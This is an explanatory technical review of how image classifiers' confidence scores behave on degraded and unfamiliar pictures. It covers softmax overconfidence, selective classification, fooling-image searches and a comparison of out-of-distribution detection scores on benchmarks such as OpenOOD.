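# Whether vision models abstain when they should: confidence and calibration on degraded and out-of-distribution images

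## When an image classifier should decline to answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. After training, they return a class for any picture, together with a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Abstention means declining to answer, either by a rule on that score or by choosing an offered "cannot tell" option. Engineers have studied it under the name "reject option" since at least 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). A reject option is meant to correct the default behaviour the survey describes, in which models "always make a prediction, even when it is likely to be inaccurate".

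*VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) builds its test set for image classifiers around ten mammals: tiger, rhinoceros, camel, giraffe, elephant, zebra, gorilla, kangaroo, bear and human. It uses these ten because biologists can define them sharply and ordinary people recognise them. A careful person shown a clear photograph of a zebra would say "zebra", and would say the same if the photograph were slightly blurred, because the stripes are still visible. Shown a nearly black photograph of a zebra at night, they would say "I can't tell". Shown a truck, they would say "none of these", with no doubt about what the picture shows.

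Lee and colleagues sorted their test pictures in much this way, into those a model must classify, those on which it must abstain, and uncertain ones that they had cropped or corrupted to varying degrees. For each uncertain picture, they asked 134 people to choose one of the ten mammals or an option reading "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable". By default, if more than half of the people picked the true animal, the picture counts as one to answer. Because the extra option combines several reasons for declining, the responses don't show which one applied, and the reason matters a good deal for a machine.

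### From a picture to ten probabilities

The early layers of a trained classifier turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers called features. In ViT-B/16, a common network design, the list has 768 entries (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*). The last layer has a set of weights for each class. It multiplies the features by those weights and adds a constant to produce one number per class, called a logit. A logit can take any value, and a high one means that the features fit that class's weights well.

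A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_10)]

All ten results are positive and sum to one. The class with the largest result is the classifier's answer, and that result, the maximum softmax probability, is the usual confidence score.

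To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the clear zebra photograph produces a logit of 8 for zebra, 2 for giraffe and 0 for the other eight classes. Softmax then gives zebra a probability of 0.99. Blur lowers the zebra logit to 5 and the probability to 0.91. The nearly black photograph produces a logit of 2 for gorilla and 0 for every other class, so the model predicts "gorilla" with probability 0.45. The truck, whose large grey shape happens to match the weights for rhinoceros, produces a logit of 5 for rhinoceros and 0 for every other class, so the model predicts "rhinoceros" with probability 0.94.

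Softmax cannot express "none of these". Ten probabilities that sum to one cannot all be small, so the largest is always at least 0.10. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. If the truck had scored −5 for rhinoceros and −10 for every other class, all poor fits, the output would still be "rhinoceros" at 0.94. The probabilities are calculated as if the picture must belong to one of the listed classes. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) makes the same point, that a classifier shown an unseen class can answer only in terms of the categories it has. Training does not teach it to do otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned to tell cats from dogs, which may label an airplane with confidence if the airplane has some feature that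 separates the two animals.

The obvious fix is to add an eleventh class, "anything else", and train it on pictures of other things. Li and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. When shown new kinds of objects, the network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Filling the mammal classifier's eleventh class with trucks and guitars would therefore probably help little with donkeys. The method needs training examples that resemble the unfamiliar objects the classifier will see later, and in an open setting such as driving, those objects differ each time.

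### Two reasons to decline

The classifier should decline to answer for both the nearly black photograph and the truck, but for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues call the first case ambiguity rejection. The dark photograph does not contain enough information to determine the label, so more training data would not necessarily help. The truck is a case of novelty rejection, because the picture is clear but far from anything in the training set.

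An ambiguity detector has to measure how clearly the picture matches one of the ten classes better than the others. The softmax probabilities provide some of that information, and a flat spread, such as 0.45 for gorilla with the rest divided among the other classes, is a reasonable warning. A novelty detector has to measure whether the picture resembles the training pictures, and the softmax spread can be a very misleading guide to that, as with the truck's 0.94. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a stand-alone filter that inspects each picture before the classifier does. Such a filter can catch novelty, but developers rarely use it for ambiguity because it has no access to the classifier's output.

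Li and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, measured what happens when one signal is used for both purposes. Many photographs in ImageNet (described below) show several objects and could reasonably take more than one label, so classifiers are rightly less certain about them, even though they show known classes. This uncertainty separated such photographs from pictures of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models also failed in the opposite way. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the known classes, their uncertainty looked the same as on ordinary pictures of known classes.

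Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for any image unlike the training data, including both images of unknown classes and images of known classes degraded by blur, darkness or noise. A novelty detector that flags everything unfamiliar will therefore reject the slightly blurred zebra, which a careful person would simply name. Training a model to be unsure on unfamiliar pictures has a similar drawback. When Li and colleagues did so, accuracy fell by over 10% on altered pictures whose labels had not changed. The two detectors agree on the nearly black photograph, which is both uninformative and unlike the training set, but differ on the blurred zebra and the truck.

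In theory, the best rule uses both. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved that the optimal score for refusing has the form

s(x) = r(x) + μ · g(x)

Here r(x) is the expected error of the best available label for image x, and g(x) is how many times likelier the image is under the distribution of outside images than under that of known classes. The constant μ sets how much g counts relative to r, and the system declines to answer when s(x) exceeds a threshold. The dark photograph has a high r, and the truck has a high g. The proof assumes that both distributions are known, but nobody knows the distribution of all images outside the ten mammal classes, and real systems have to estimate both terms. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a practical version that uses two scores and two thresholds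 to decide whether an image belongs to a known class and, if so, whether its label can be trusted. The extra score helped clearly when the unknown classes looked very different from the known ones, as trucks do from mammals, and only marginally when they looked similar, as donkeys do.

### ImageNet and ImageNet-C

Most measurements in this field use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes in its standard version. To get images of unknown classes, researchers either use pictures from other sources or split ImageNet itself. For example, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz trained models on 266 of its classes and tested them on another 266 that were not used in training.

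The usual source of degraded images is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (heavy), so each photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The corruptions fall under noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and many imitate a physical cause, such as grain from low light, streaks from a moving camera or ice on a lens. A corrupted image keeps its original label however bad the damage, so the benchmark's error rate does not account for refusals, even when a person could make out nothing. For this reason, Lee and colleagues, who used the same corruptions at ten intensities, also had to collect human answers.

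### Coverage and selective risk

Accuracy alone doesn't describe a system that may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system as a classifier paired with a selection function, which either passes on the classifier's answer or replaces it with "don't know". Two numbers summarize the result: coverage, the share of images answered, and selective risk, the error rate among those answered.

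Suppose the mammal classifier receives ten pictures.

| Picture | Answer | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear zebra | zebra | 0.99 | yes |
| Clear elephant | elephant | 0.98 | yes |
| Clear giraffe | giraffe | 0.97 | yes |
| Truck | rhinoceros | 0.94 | no |
| Slightly blurred zebra | zebra | 0.91 | yes |
| Clear bear | bear | 0.88 | yes |
| Camel in fog | camel | 0.74 | yes |
| Gorilla in shade | bear | 0.62 | no |
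| Noisy tiger | tiger | 0.55 | yes |
| Nearly black photograph (a zebra) | gorilla | 0.45 | no |

If the classifier answers everything, it gets three of the ten pictures wrong, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.70, it answers seven and gets one wrong, for a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 14%. Raising the threshold leads to more refusals and usually, but not always, lowers the risk. At 0.92, the classifier answers four pictures and gets the truck wrong, so the risk rises to 25%. The risk reaches zero only above 0.94, where coverage is 30%.

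Answering fewer images in exchange for a lower error rate can be worthwhile on real photographs. Geifman and El-Yaniv used maximum softmax probability to measure confidence on ImageNet and found that networks of that period had an error of about 10% on the 60% of images where they were most confident. Networks have changed since, but Shin and Kim still treat maximum softmax probability as the standard baseline in 2026.

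Published risk figures aren't always comparable, because papers count the truck differently. Li, Sha and colleagues count every answered unknown-class image as an error, whereas Franc and colleagues compute selective risk over known-class images only. At the 0.70 threshold, the same seven answers have a risk of 14% under the first definition and 0% under the second. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found four separate research fields working on failure detection, each with its own metrics and baselines. The stricter count is more sensible for anyone who has to act on the answers, since a truck labelled "rhinoceros" does the same damage whether or not trucks are a known class.

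### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a confidence score reliable may have any of three properties in mind, and a model can have one without the others.

One is ranking, which means that right answers should get higher scores than wrong ones. Error-detection AUROC measures this as the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. The system got seven of the ten pictures right and three wrong, which gives 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. A perfect ranking would put the truck at the bottom with the other two errors, and the system could then answer seven pictures without a mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that a threshold relies only on the ranking of the scores, so they do not have to be true probabilities.

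The level of the scores matters for calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The classifier in the table is overconfident because its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 70%. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, averages such gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence. Halving every score would make the classifier badly underconfident without changing the ranking. Conversely, a classifier that gave all ten answers a confidence of 70% would match its accuracy perfectly but give no help in deciding which answers to trust.

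Whether the decision to answer or abstain is right depends on what the picture shows and how serious an error would be. Lee and colleagues score this decision directly. A model gets one point for a correct answer on a picture that people can recognise, or for abstaining on a picture that calls for it. It gets nothing for abstaining unnecessarily and loses c points for a wrong answer, where the user sets c. It also gets nothing for a correct answer on a picture most people could not make out, so a lucky guess of "zebra" for the dark photograph would not change its score.

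If people would recognise every animal in the table except the one in the dark, answering all ten pictures scores 7 − 3c, where c is the penalty for an error. A threshold of 0.70 scores 7 − c, and a threshold of 0.95 scores 5 for any c. When the penalty is one point, the 0.70 threshold is the best of the three. At three points the 0.95 threshold is best, although the classifier and its confidence scores have not changed. At ten points the 0.70 threshold scores −3, which is worse than the 2 a system would score by declining every picture.

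## Why softmax confidence can stay high on a meaningless image

The truck in the ten-picture example received a confidence of 0.94 although it belongs to none of the ten classes. This overconfidence starts with softmax, and training makes it worse.

### How the size of the logits sets the score

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the logits 6 for zebra, 3 for giraffe and 1 for bear. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(6) leaves only the gaps between the logits:

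p(zebra) = 1 / [1 + exp(−3) + exp(−5)] = 0.946

As with the truck, lowering every logit by the same amount would not change this score, but multiplying the logits would. Doubling them to 12, 6 and 2 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the score to 0.997, and halving them to 3, 1.5 and 0.5 lowers it to 0.766. A high score therefore means that one class's logit is well above the others, and the size of that gap depends partly on the general scale of the network's weights, which does not depend on the picture.

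### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each picture is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the picture with logits 6, 3 and 1 shows a zebra, the network already classifies it correctly, but its loss is still 0.055, and doubling the logits would cut that to 0.0025. The next training step therefore still pushes the zebra logit up and the other two down. The push on the zebra logit is proportional to 1 − p(zebra), so it weakens as the probability approaches 1 but never reaches zero.

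Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above one lowers the loss on every image, so no finite set of weights is best. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that when a model can classify its data without error, the size of the weights grows towards infinity as training continues. In practice, training stops long before that, and engineers usually limit the growth with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

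The enlarged weights apply to every picture the network receives. Cross-entropy rewards the right label on the training pictures but doesn't directly constrain the output on any others. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, offer this as a simple explanation for confident mistakes on kinds of pictures that are almost absent from the training set.

### What happens far from the training data

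Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, softmax confidence approaches 1 as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction.

The proof relies on the ReLU, a common unit that passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we fix which of these units are on and which are off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the logits are a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. Each on-off pattern holds within one flat-sided region of the space of possible inputs, and there are finitely many regions.

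Multiplying all the pixel values of any image by a growing number α moves the image outward along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and return to it, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit equals α times a fixed slope, plus a constant. If the slopes for zebra, giraffe and bear were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the constants were zero, α = 10 would give logits of 6, 3 and 1 and a score of 0.946 for zebra. At α = 20 the score would be 0.997, and it would approach 1 as α kept growing.

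The theorem covers networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and max or average pooling. It does not cover the attention layers of ViT-B/16. It also requires that no two class logits have identical slopes throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, only delays the rise in confidence.

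High confidence far from the training data depends on how the network computes its logits, not on softmax alone. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, these terms approach zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. A later design adds a class to an ordinary network and gives that class most of the probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this network cannot become arbitrarily confident there in any of the original classes.

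### Why the theorem does not settle the case of photographs

The proof needs α to grow without limit, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so brightening a picture soon turns it white and it can go no further along the straight line. Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also gives no estimate of how large α must be, so a network could in principle behave well everywhere inside the permitted range and badly only outside it.

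They tested how far the effect reaches into that range with four networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and CIFAR-100, with a hundred). Starting from random noise, they looked for the smallest α that gave a score of 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, so most of the scaled inputs were not valid images. When they clipped the values to the permitted range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the inputs still received a score above 95%. At a factor of 8, clipping sets roughly seven-eighths of the values to their maximum, leaving a nearly white picture with scattered specks.

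Confidence is lower on noise without the scaling, but still high. Hein and colleagues smoothed random images, stretched them to full contrast and averaged the networks' confidence on them. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.83 on this noise, compared with 0.95 on its own test photographs. The digit network averaged 0.46, compared with 0.99 on its own test images. Both noise averages are far above 0.10, the confidence of a uniform guess among ten classes. These baseline networks were trained with weight decay.

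Adding noise images to the training set, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target, lowered average confidence on noise to 0.10 without hurting accuracy on ordinary pictures. But the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show objects from classes it wasn't trained on, was 0.76 both before and after. Training a network to give low confidence on noise therefore doesn't necessarily make it less confident when it assigns a wrong class to an unfamiliar object.

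### Images found by search

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that valid images can be meaningless to people and still receive scores near 100%. They ran an evolutionary search on AlexNet, a leading network of the time. The search altered an image at random, kept the change if the score for some class rose, and repeated this thousands of times.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (Nguyen et al., 2015) used an evolutionary search to find images that an ImageNet classifier would label with high confidence. The search generated images in two ways. Changing individual pixels produced images that looked like television static, and this mostly failed, with a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, although 45 classes reached 99%. Evolving small formulas that generate regular patterns raised the median to 88.11%, about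 the same as for natural photographs.

The patterns often contained some feature of the class. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues attributed the high scores to how a classifier divides the space of possible images. A classifier only has to separate the classes, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be much larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region can score highly without resembling any of those photographs.

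Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the experiment with newer networks in *SPOOF* (2025). They also added a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. The table gives the median percentage score over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns, original settings | 90.8 | 51.6 | 79.5 |
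| Regular patterns, longer search | 99.2 | 81.8 | 92.4 |
| Pixel static, original settings | 25.9 | 28.7 | 95.1 |
| Pixel static, longer search | 99.9 | 79.5 | 99.5 |
| A few pixels on black | 96.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |

The AlexNet figures closely match the 2014 figures. Newer designs are no safer overall. ResNet-50 resisted the two older searches best, but ViT-B/16, the most recent of the three, had almost no resistance to static. In the last row, the final images differ from plain black in fewer than 4% of their pixels. The medians hide some variation. ResNet-50's mean score in that row is only 79.5%, which indicates that a minority of classes were much harder to reach.

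Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cut the median score for patterned images on ImageNet from 88.1% to 11.7%, but on handwritten digits the search still reached 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. In the newer experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the score for patterned images on AlexNet fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, possibly because they retrained only the last layer. The extra class cut the score for static on ResNet-50 from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the few-pixel search reached 99.7% on the same retrained network when allowed more attempts.

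These experiments show that such images exist and that a program can find them if it can query the network up to about 50,000 times per class. They don't show how often a camera would produce one. Search can also work on real photographs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes altered ImageNet pictures on which a ResNet-152 stayed at 100% while the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, fell to 33%.

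### When degradation lowers the score

The scaling argument also works in reverse. Classifiers usually subtract the average colour from a picture, so a flat grey image becomes an input of zeros, and reducing the contrast multiplies the input by a number below one. In a ReLU network without added constants, halving the contrast would halve every logit. The predicted class would stay the same, but its score would fall from 0.946 to 0.766, and at zero contrast all classes would be equally likely. Real networks do have added constants, and many rescale the numbers between layers, so the fall is less regular, but the argument still gives a reason to expect faded pictures to score lower.

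Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar tendency under other kinds of change. They rotated handwritten digits, added increasing noise to photographs of cars and tested several datasets of unfamiliar pictures. As the inputs moved further from the training data, the outputs tended to approach the best fixed answer for a network that ignores the picture. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 0.10 for each.

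They traced the tendency to the size of the features. After training, each layer responds strongly only to the few directions that the training pictures use. Features from unfamiliar pictures line up less well with these directions, so they shrink as they pass through the later layers. Eventually the constants added in each layer dominate the output and produce something close to the average training label. If the features behind the logits 6, 3 and 1 shrank tenfold and the constants favoured no class, the logits would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the softmax confidence would be 0.43.

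Hein and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this one because the two concern different inputs. In the first, the input can grow without limit. In the second, the input's size is assumed to be limited, and its features must then fall in a narrow set of directions to keep the output large. Random damage will usually miss those directions. A search that keeps every change that raises the score is likely to find them, and Kang and colleagues list adversarial inputs, images altered to mislead the network, as an exception to their rule.

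Ordinary noise can be an exception too, since the score averaged 0.83 on smoothed, high-contrast noise. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which kinds of unfamiliar image will lower the score, or by how much.

### Whether the score falls as far as accuracy

Softmax confidence can tell a model when to abstain only if it falls roughly as accuracy falls. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured both under two kinds of change. They trained ResNet-50 networks to sort pictures into broad categories such as "dog" or "bird", using only some of the subtypes in each, then tested them on clear pictures of the remaining subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from training. The right answer for these pictures is still a category the networks were trained on.

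For comparison, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to pictures of the familiar subtypes, choosing for each corruption the severity that lowered accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. All figures are in percentage points.

| Test set | Accuracy lost (approx.) | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ImageNet categories | 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
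| 17 groups of living things | 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| 26 groups of man-made objects | 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| 25 biological orders | 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

Under corruption, the average score fell by about three-fifths as much as accuracy, so the networks were more overconfident on damaged pictures than on clean ones. On the unseen subtypes, the score fell by only about a third as much as accuracy. The problem is worse for these pictures because they are clear, so their quality doesn't indicate that they are unfamiliar.

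The worst case was "big cat", for which training had included only three subtypes. Accuracy dropped from 96% to 5% on unseen subtypes, and the expected calibration error reached 81 points. For "dog", with 117 subtypes in training, accuracy fell only from 99% to 96%. Li and Hoiem had found a similar failure in a gender classifier trained on faces aged 18 to 59. Among its answers with at least 99% confidence, errors were 12 times as common for people outside that age range.

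Kang and colleagues had tested two of the same collections of unseen subtypes and reported that outputs moved towards the cautious fixed answer. Both findings can hold, because Su and colleagues measured whether the outputs moved far enough.

The contrast between corruption and unseen subtypes may depend on whether the network was pretrained. Su and colleagues trained their main networks from scratch. When they started instead from a network pretrained on ImageNet, its confidence fell by almost the same amount for each point of accuracy lost to corruption (0.56 points) as for each point lost to unseen subtypes (0.52 points). Most practical systems start from pretrained networks, so the difference between the two cases is probably smaller for them than the table shows.

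These figures are averages over corruption types, so they cannot show whether noise is safer than fog. The evidence for single types is older and more limited. For added noise, Kang and colleagues saw confidence fall on small photographs. In *Perception Over Time*, Daniali and Kim (2022) reduced the quality of photographs from ten ImageNet classes in ten steps, using JPEG compression, Gaussian blur or a method modelled on the visual cortex. The four classifiers they tested could give confident wrong answers on pictures too poor to recognise, and their confidence scores jumped up and down as the quality improved. Seven volunteers shown the same kinds of pictures became more confident gradually, but the sample is tiny, and they saw each picture from worst to best, which would itself smooth their answers.

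Confidence can also stay high on blurred images in newer systems. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives an example in which Claude, a vision-language model (one that gives text answers to questions about images), had to say where a photograph was taken. With little blur, it correctly answered Kyoto and stated 90% confidence. On the most blurred version, it incorrectly answered Lake Como and still stated 75% confidence.

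## Scores for detecting images outside the training distribution

Maximum softmax probability fails on the truck because it depends only on the differences between logits. Most proposed replacements leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a different score from its logits or features. Some of these scores are high for familiar images and others for unfamiliar ones. Engineers usually set the threshold so that 95% of validation images from known classes pass.

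### Scores from the logits

Entropy uses all the class probabilities instead of only the largest:

H = −[p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_K log p_K]

Entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all K classes are equally probable (2.30 for ten classes). It detects ambiguity well, but it uses only the softmax probabilities, so it misses images of unknown classes that the model labels confidently.

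ODIN, a method from 2018, changes the softmax score in two ways. It first divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature:

S(x) = exp(z_max/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

With a large T, often 1,000, the score no longer saturates near 1 and depends almost entirely on how far the top logit stands above the average logit. ODIN then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S, and calculates S again on the altered picture:

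x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x))

ODIN's shift to the input tends to raise the score more for pictures of known classes than for others, which widens the gap between the two groups' scores. ODIN still depends on differences between logits, so it misses pictures that fit every class badly but fit one class less badly than the rest.

The energy score also takes in the level of the logits:

E(x) = T · log[exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

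T is usually 1, which makes the result slightly above the largest logit. A simpler score, MaxLogit, is just the largest logit. The table shows four scores computed from the invented logits of the ten-mammal classifier. The ODIN column uses T = 10 and leaves out the pixel step.

| Picture | Maximum softmax | Entropy | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear zebra | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.194 | 8.01 |
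| Slightly blurred zebra | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.152 | 5.10 |
| Truck | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.155 | 5.06 |
| Truck, every logit 10 lower | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.155 | −4.94 |
| Nearly black photograph | 0.45 | 1.89 | 0.119 | 2.80 |

Only energy separates the two versions of the truck. It also puts the first truck below the blurred zebra, but by just 0.04, so almost any threshold that rejects one rejects the other. Energy misses unknown-class pictures that produce a large logit for some class. It can also fail far from the training data, because Hein and colleagues showed that logits keep growing there. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) makes this objection to MaxLogit, whose confidence often rises as pictures get less familiar.

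### Scores from the features

Distance scores compare a picture's features with those of the training pictures. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average:

M(x) = min over k of (φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k)

φ(x) is the picture's feature list, μ_k is the average feature list of class k, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how training features spread around their class averages. Multiplying by its inverse makes an offset count for less in directions where training pictures vary a lot. The score treats each class as a single oval cloud. If brown bears and polar bears formed two separate clouds, the "bear" average would lie in the empty space between them, and an unknown animal there would look typical.

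The k-nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about how features are distributed. It compares a new image's features with stored features from many images of known classes. The score is either the distance to the k-th nearest stored image or the average distance to the nearest k.

A classifier with two features, a and b, shows how the nearest-neighbour score differs from softmax. Suppose its three training images of zebras lie at (2, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and its three of giraffes at (−2, 0), (−2, 1) and (−3, 0). The two classes differ only in a, so the trained classifier doesn't use b, and its logits are a for zebra and −a for giraffe. The nearest-neighbour score here is the distance to the second-nearest training image. Each training image is at most about 1.41 from its second-nearest neighbour, so a threshold of 1.5 accepts them all.

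| New picture | Features | Softmax for "zebra" | Second-nearest distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | (3, 8) | 0.998 | 8.00 | 267 |
| Blurred zebra | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.917 | 1.00 | 5.8 |
| Noisy zebra | (2.5, 3) | 0.993 | 3.04 | 32 |
| Donkey | (2.2, 0.3) | 0.988 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

Softmax gives the truck a higher score than the training zebra at (2, 0), which gets 0.982, because the truck's unusual value of b has no effect on the logits. The nearest-neighbour score rejects the truck, but at the same threshold it also rejects the noisy zebra, which the classifier labels correctly. Raising the threshold to 3.1 would accept the noisy zebra and still reject the truck. No threshold can reject the donkey and accept the blurred zebra, because the donkey's features lie closer to the training zebras.

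The donkey is a typical example of an unfamiliar image that both distance scores miss. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that a classifier's features tend to omit whatever is irrelevant to its own classes, which may include the details that would mark an image as unfamiliar. For example, a network that learned to separate zebras from giraffes by neck length may not encode ear length, which would help distinguish a donkey from a zebra.

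OpenMax, from 2016, combines distances with an extra "unknown" class. It stores the average logits of each class's correctly classified training pictures, and fits a curve to the distances of the most extreme ones. For a new picture, the curve gives each leading class a weight w_k between 0 and 1, which is high if the picture lies unusually far from that class's average. In simplified form, OpenMax then moves part of each logit to the unknown class before applying softmax:

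new z_k = z_k · (1 − w_k)
z_unknown = w_1 z_1 + … + w_K z_K

If the truck image's weight for rhinoceros were 0.8, OpenMax would split its rhinoceros logit of 5 into 1 for rhinoceros and 4 for unknown, giving the unknown class a probability of 0.82. OpenMax fails to reject an unfamiliar image when its logits resemble those of a known class.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately on the same task. Their average probabilities give a confidence score, and Belghazi and Lopez-Paz also measure how much the members disagree:

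D(x) = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of the members' H

Suppose one network gives the truck a probability of 0.94 for rhinoceros and a second gives it 0.94 for elephant. Each network's probabilities have an entropy of 0.34, the averaged probabilities have a total entropy of 0.96, and D is 0.62, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If both networks gave the truck the same probabilities, with 0.94 for rhinoceros, D would be zero and would fail to flag the truck. D would also be zero if both gave the nearly black photograph the same flat probabilities, so total entropy is the better measure of ambiguity.

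A single network can imitate an ensemble by using dropout at test time. The system runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a different random set of units on each pass, and treats the passes as ensemble members. Because the passes share most of their weights, they are more likely than separately trained networks to make the same mistake.

In their 2021 comparison on ImageNet classes, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz found two leading options, ensembles of ordinary classifiers and single MIMO networks. A MIMO network learns to label several pictures at once and receives copies of the same picture at test time. An ensemble of five requires five times as much computation per picture as a single classifier.

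### How the scores compare on unknown classes

The most widely used comparison of these scores is *OpenOOD* (2022), whose second version moved to larger tests. It sorts images of unknown classes into "near" and "far" sets. For CIFAR-10, the near images show other everyday objects, and the far ones show digits, textures and scenes. A 2025 survey, *Towards Open World Detection*, still presents these splits as the usual benchmarks.

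*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores on the same networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The figures below are AUROCs for novelty, the chance that a known-class image scores as more familiar than an unknown-class one. They do not measure the classifier's accuracy.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
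|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenMax | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH, which sets most of an image's features to zero before calculating the logits, was the best score on ImageNet but one of the worst on CIFAR-10. No method was best on every benchmark. Most alternatives beat maximum softmax probability at detecting images far from the ImageNet classes. On images close to those classes, no alternative beat it by more than two points, and the nearest-neighbour score did worse. The Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing on these close images, although a variant that corrects for how unusual an image is overall reached an AUROC of 0.77.

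Part of the gap between the near and far groups on ImageNet comes from how Zhang and colleagues built the test. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that they could not easily decide which unknown classes were similar, so they grouped the test sets by how hard they were to detect. The CIFAR-10 test sets are grouped by content and show a smaller gap.

Two newer networks, both vision transformers, classified ImageNet about five points more accurately than the ResNet-50 but detected unknown classes no better. ASH did much worse on the transformers. Methods designed around one type of network may not suit another. The best result on unknown classes similar to ImageNet's, 0.82, came from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training picture.

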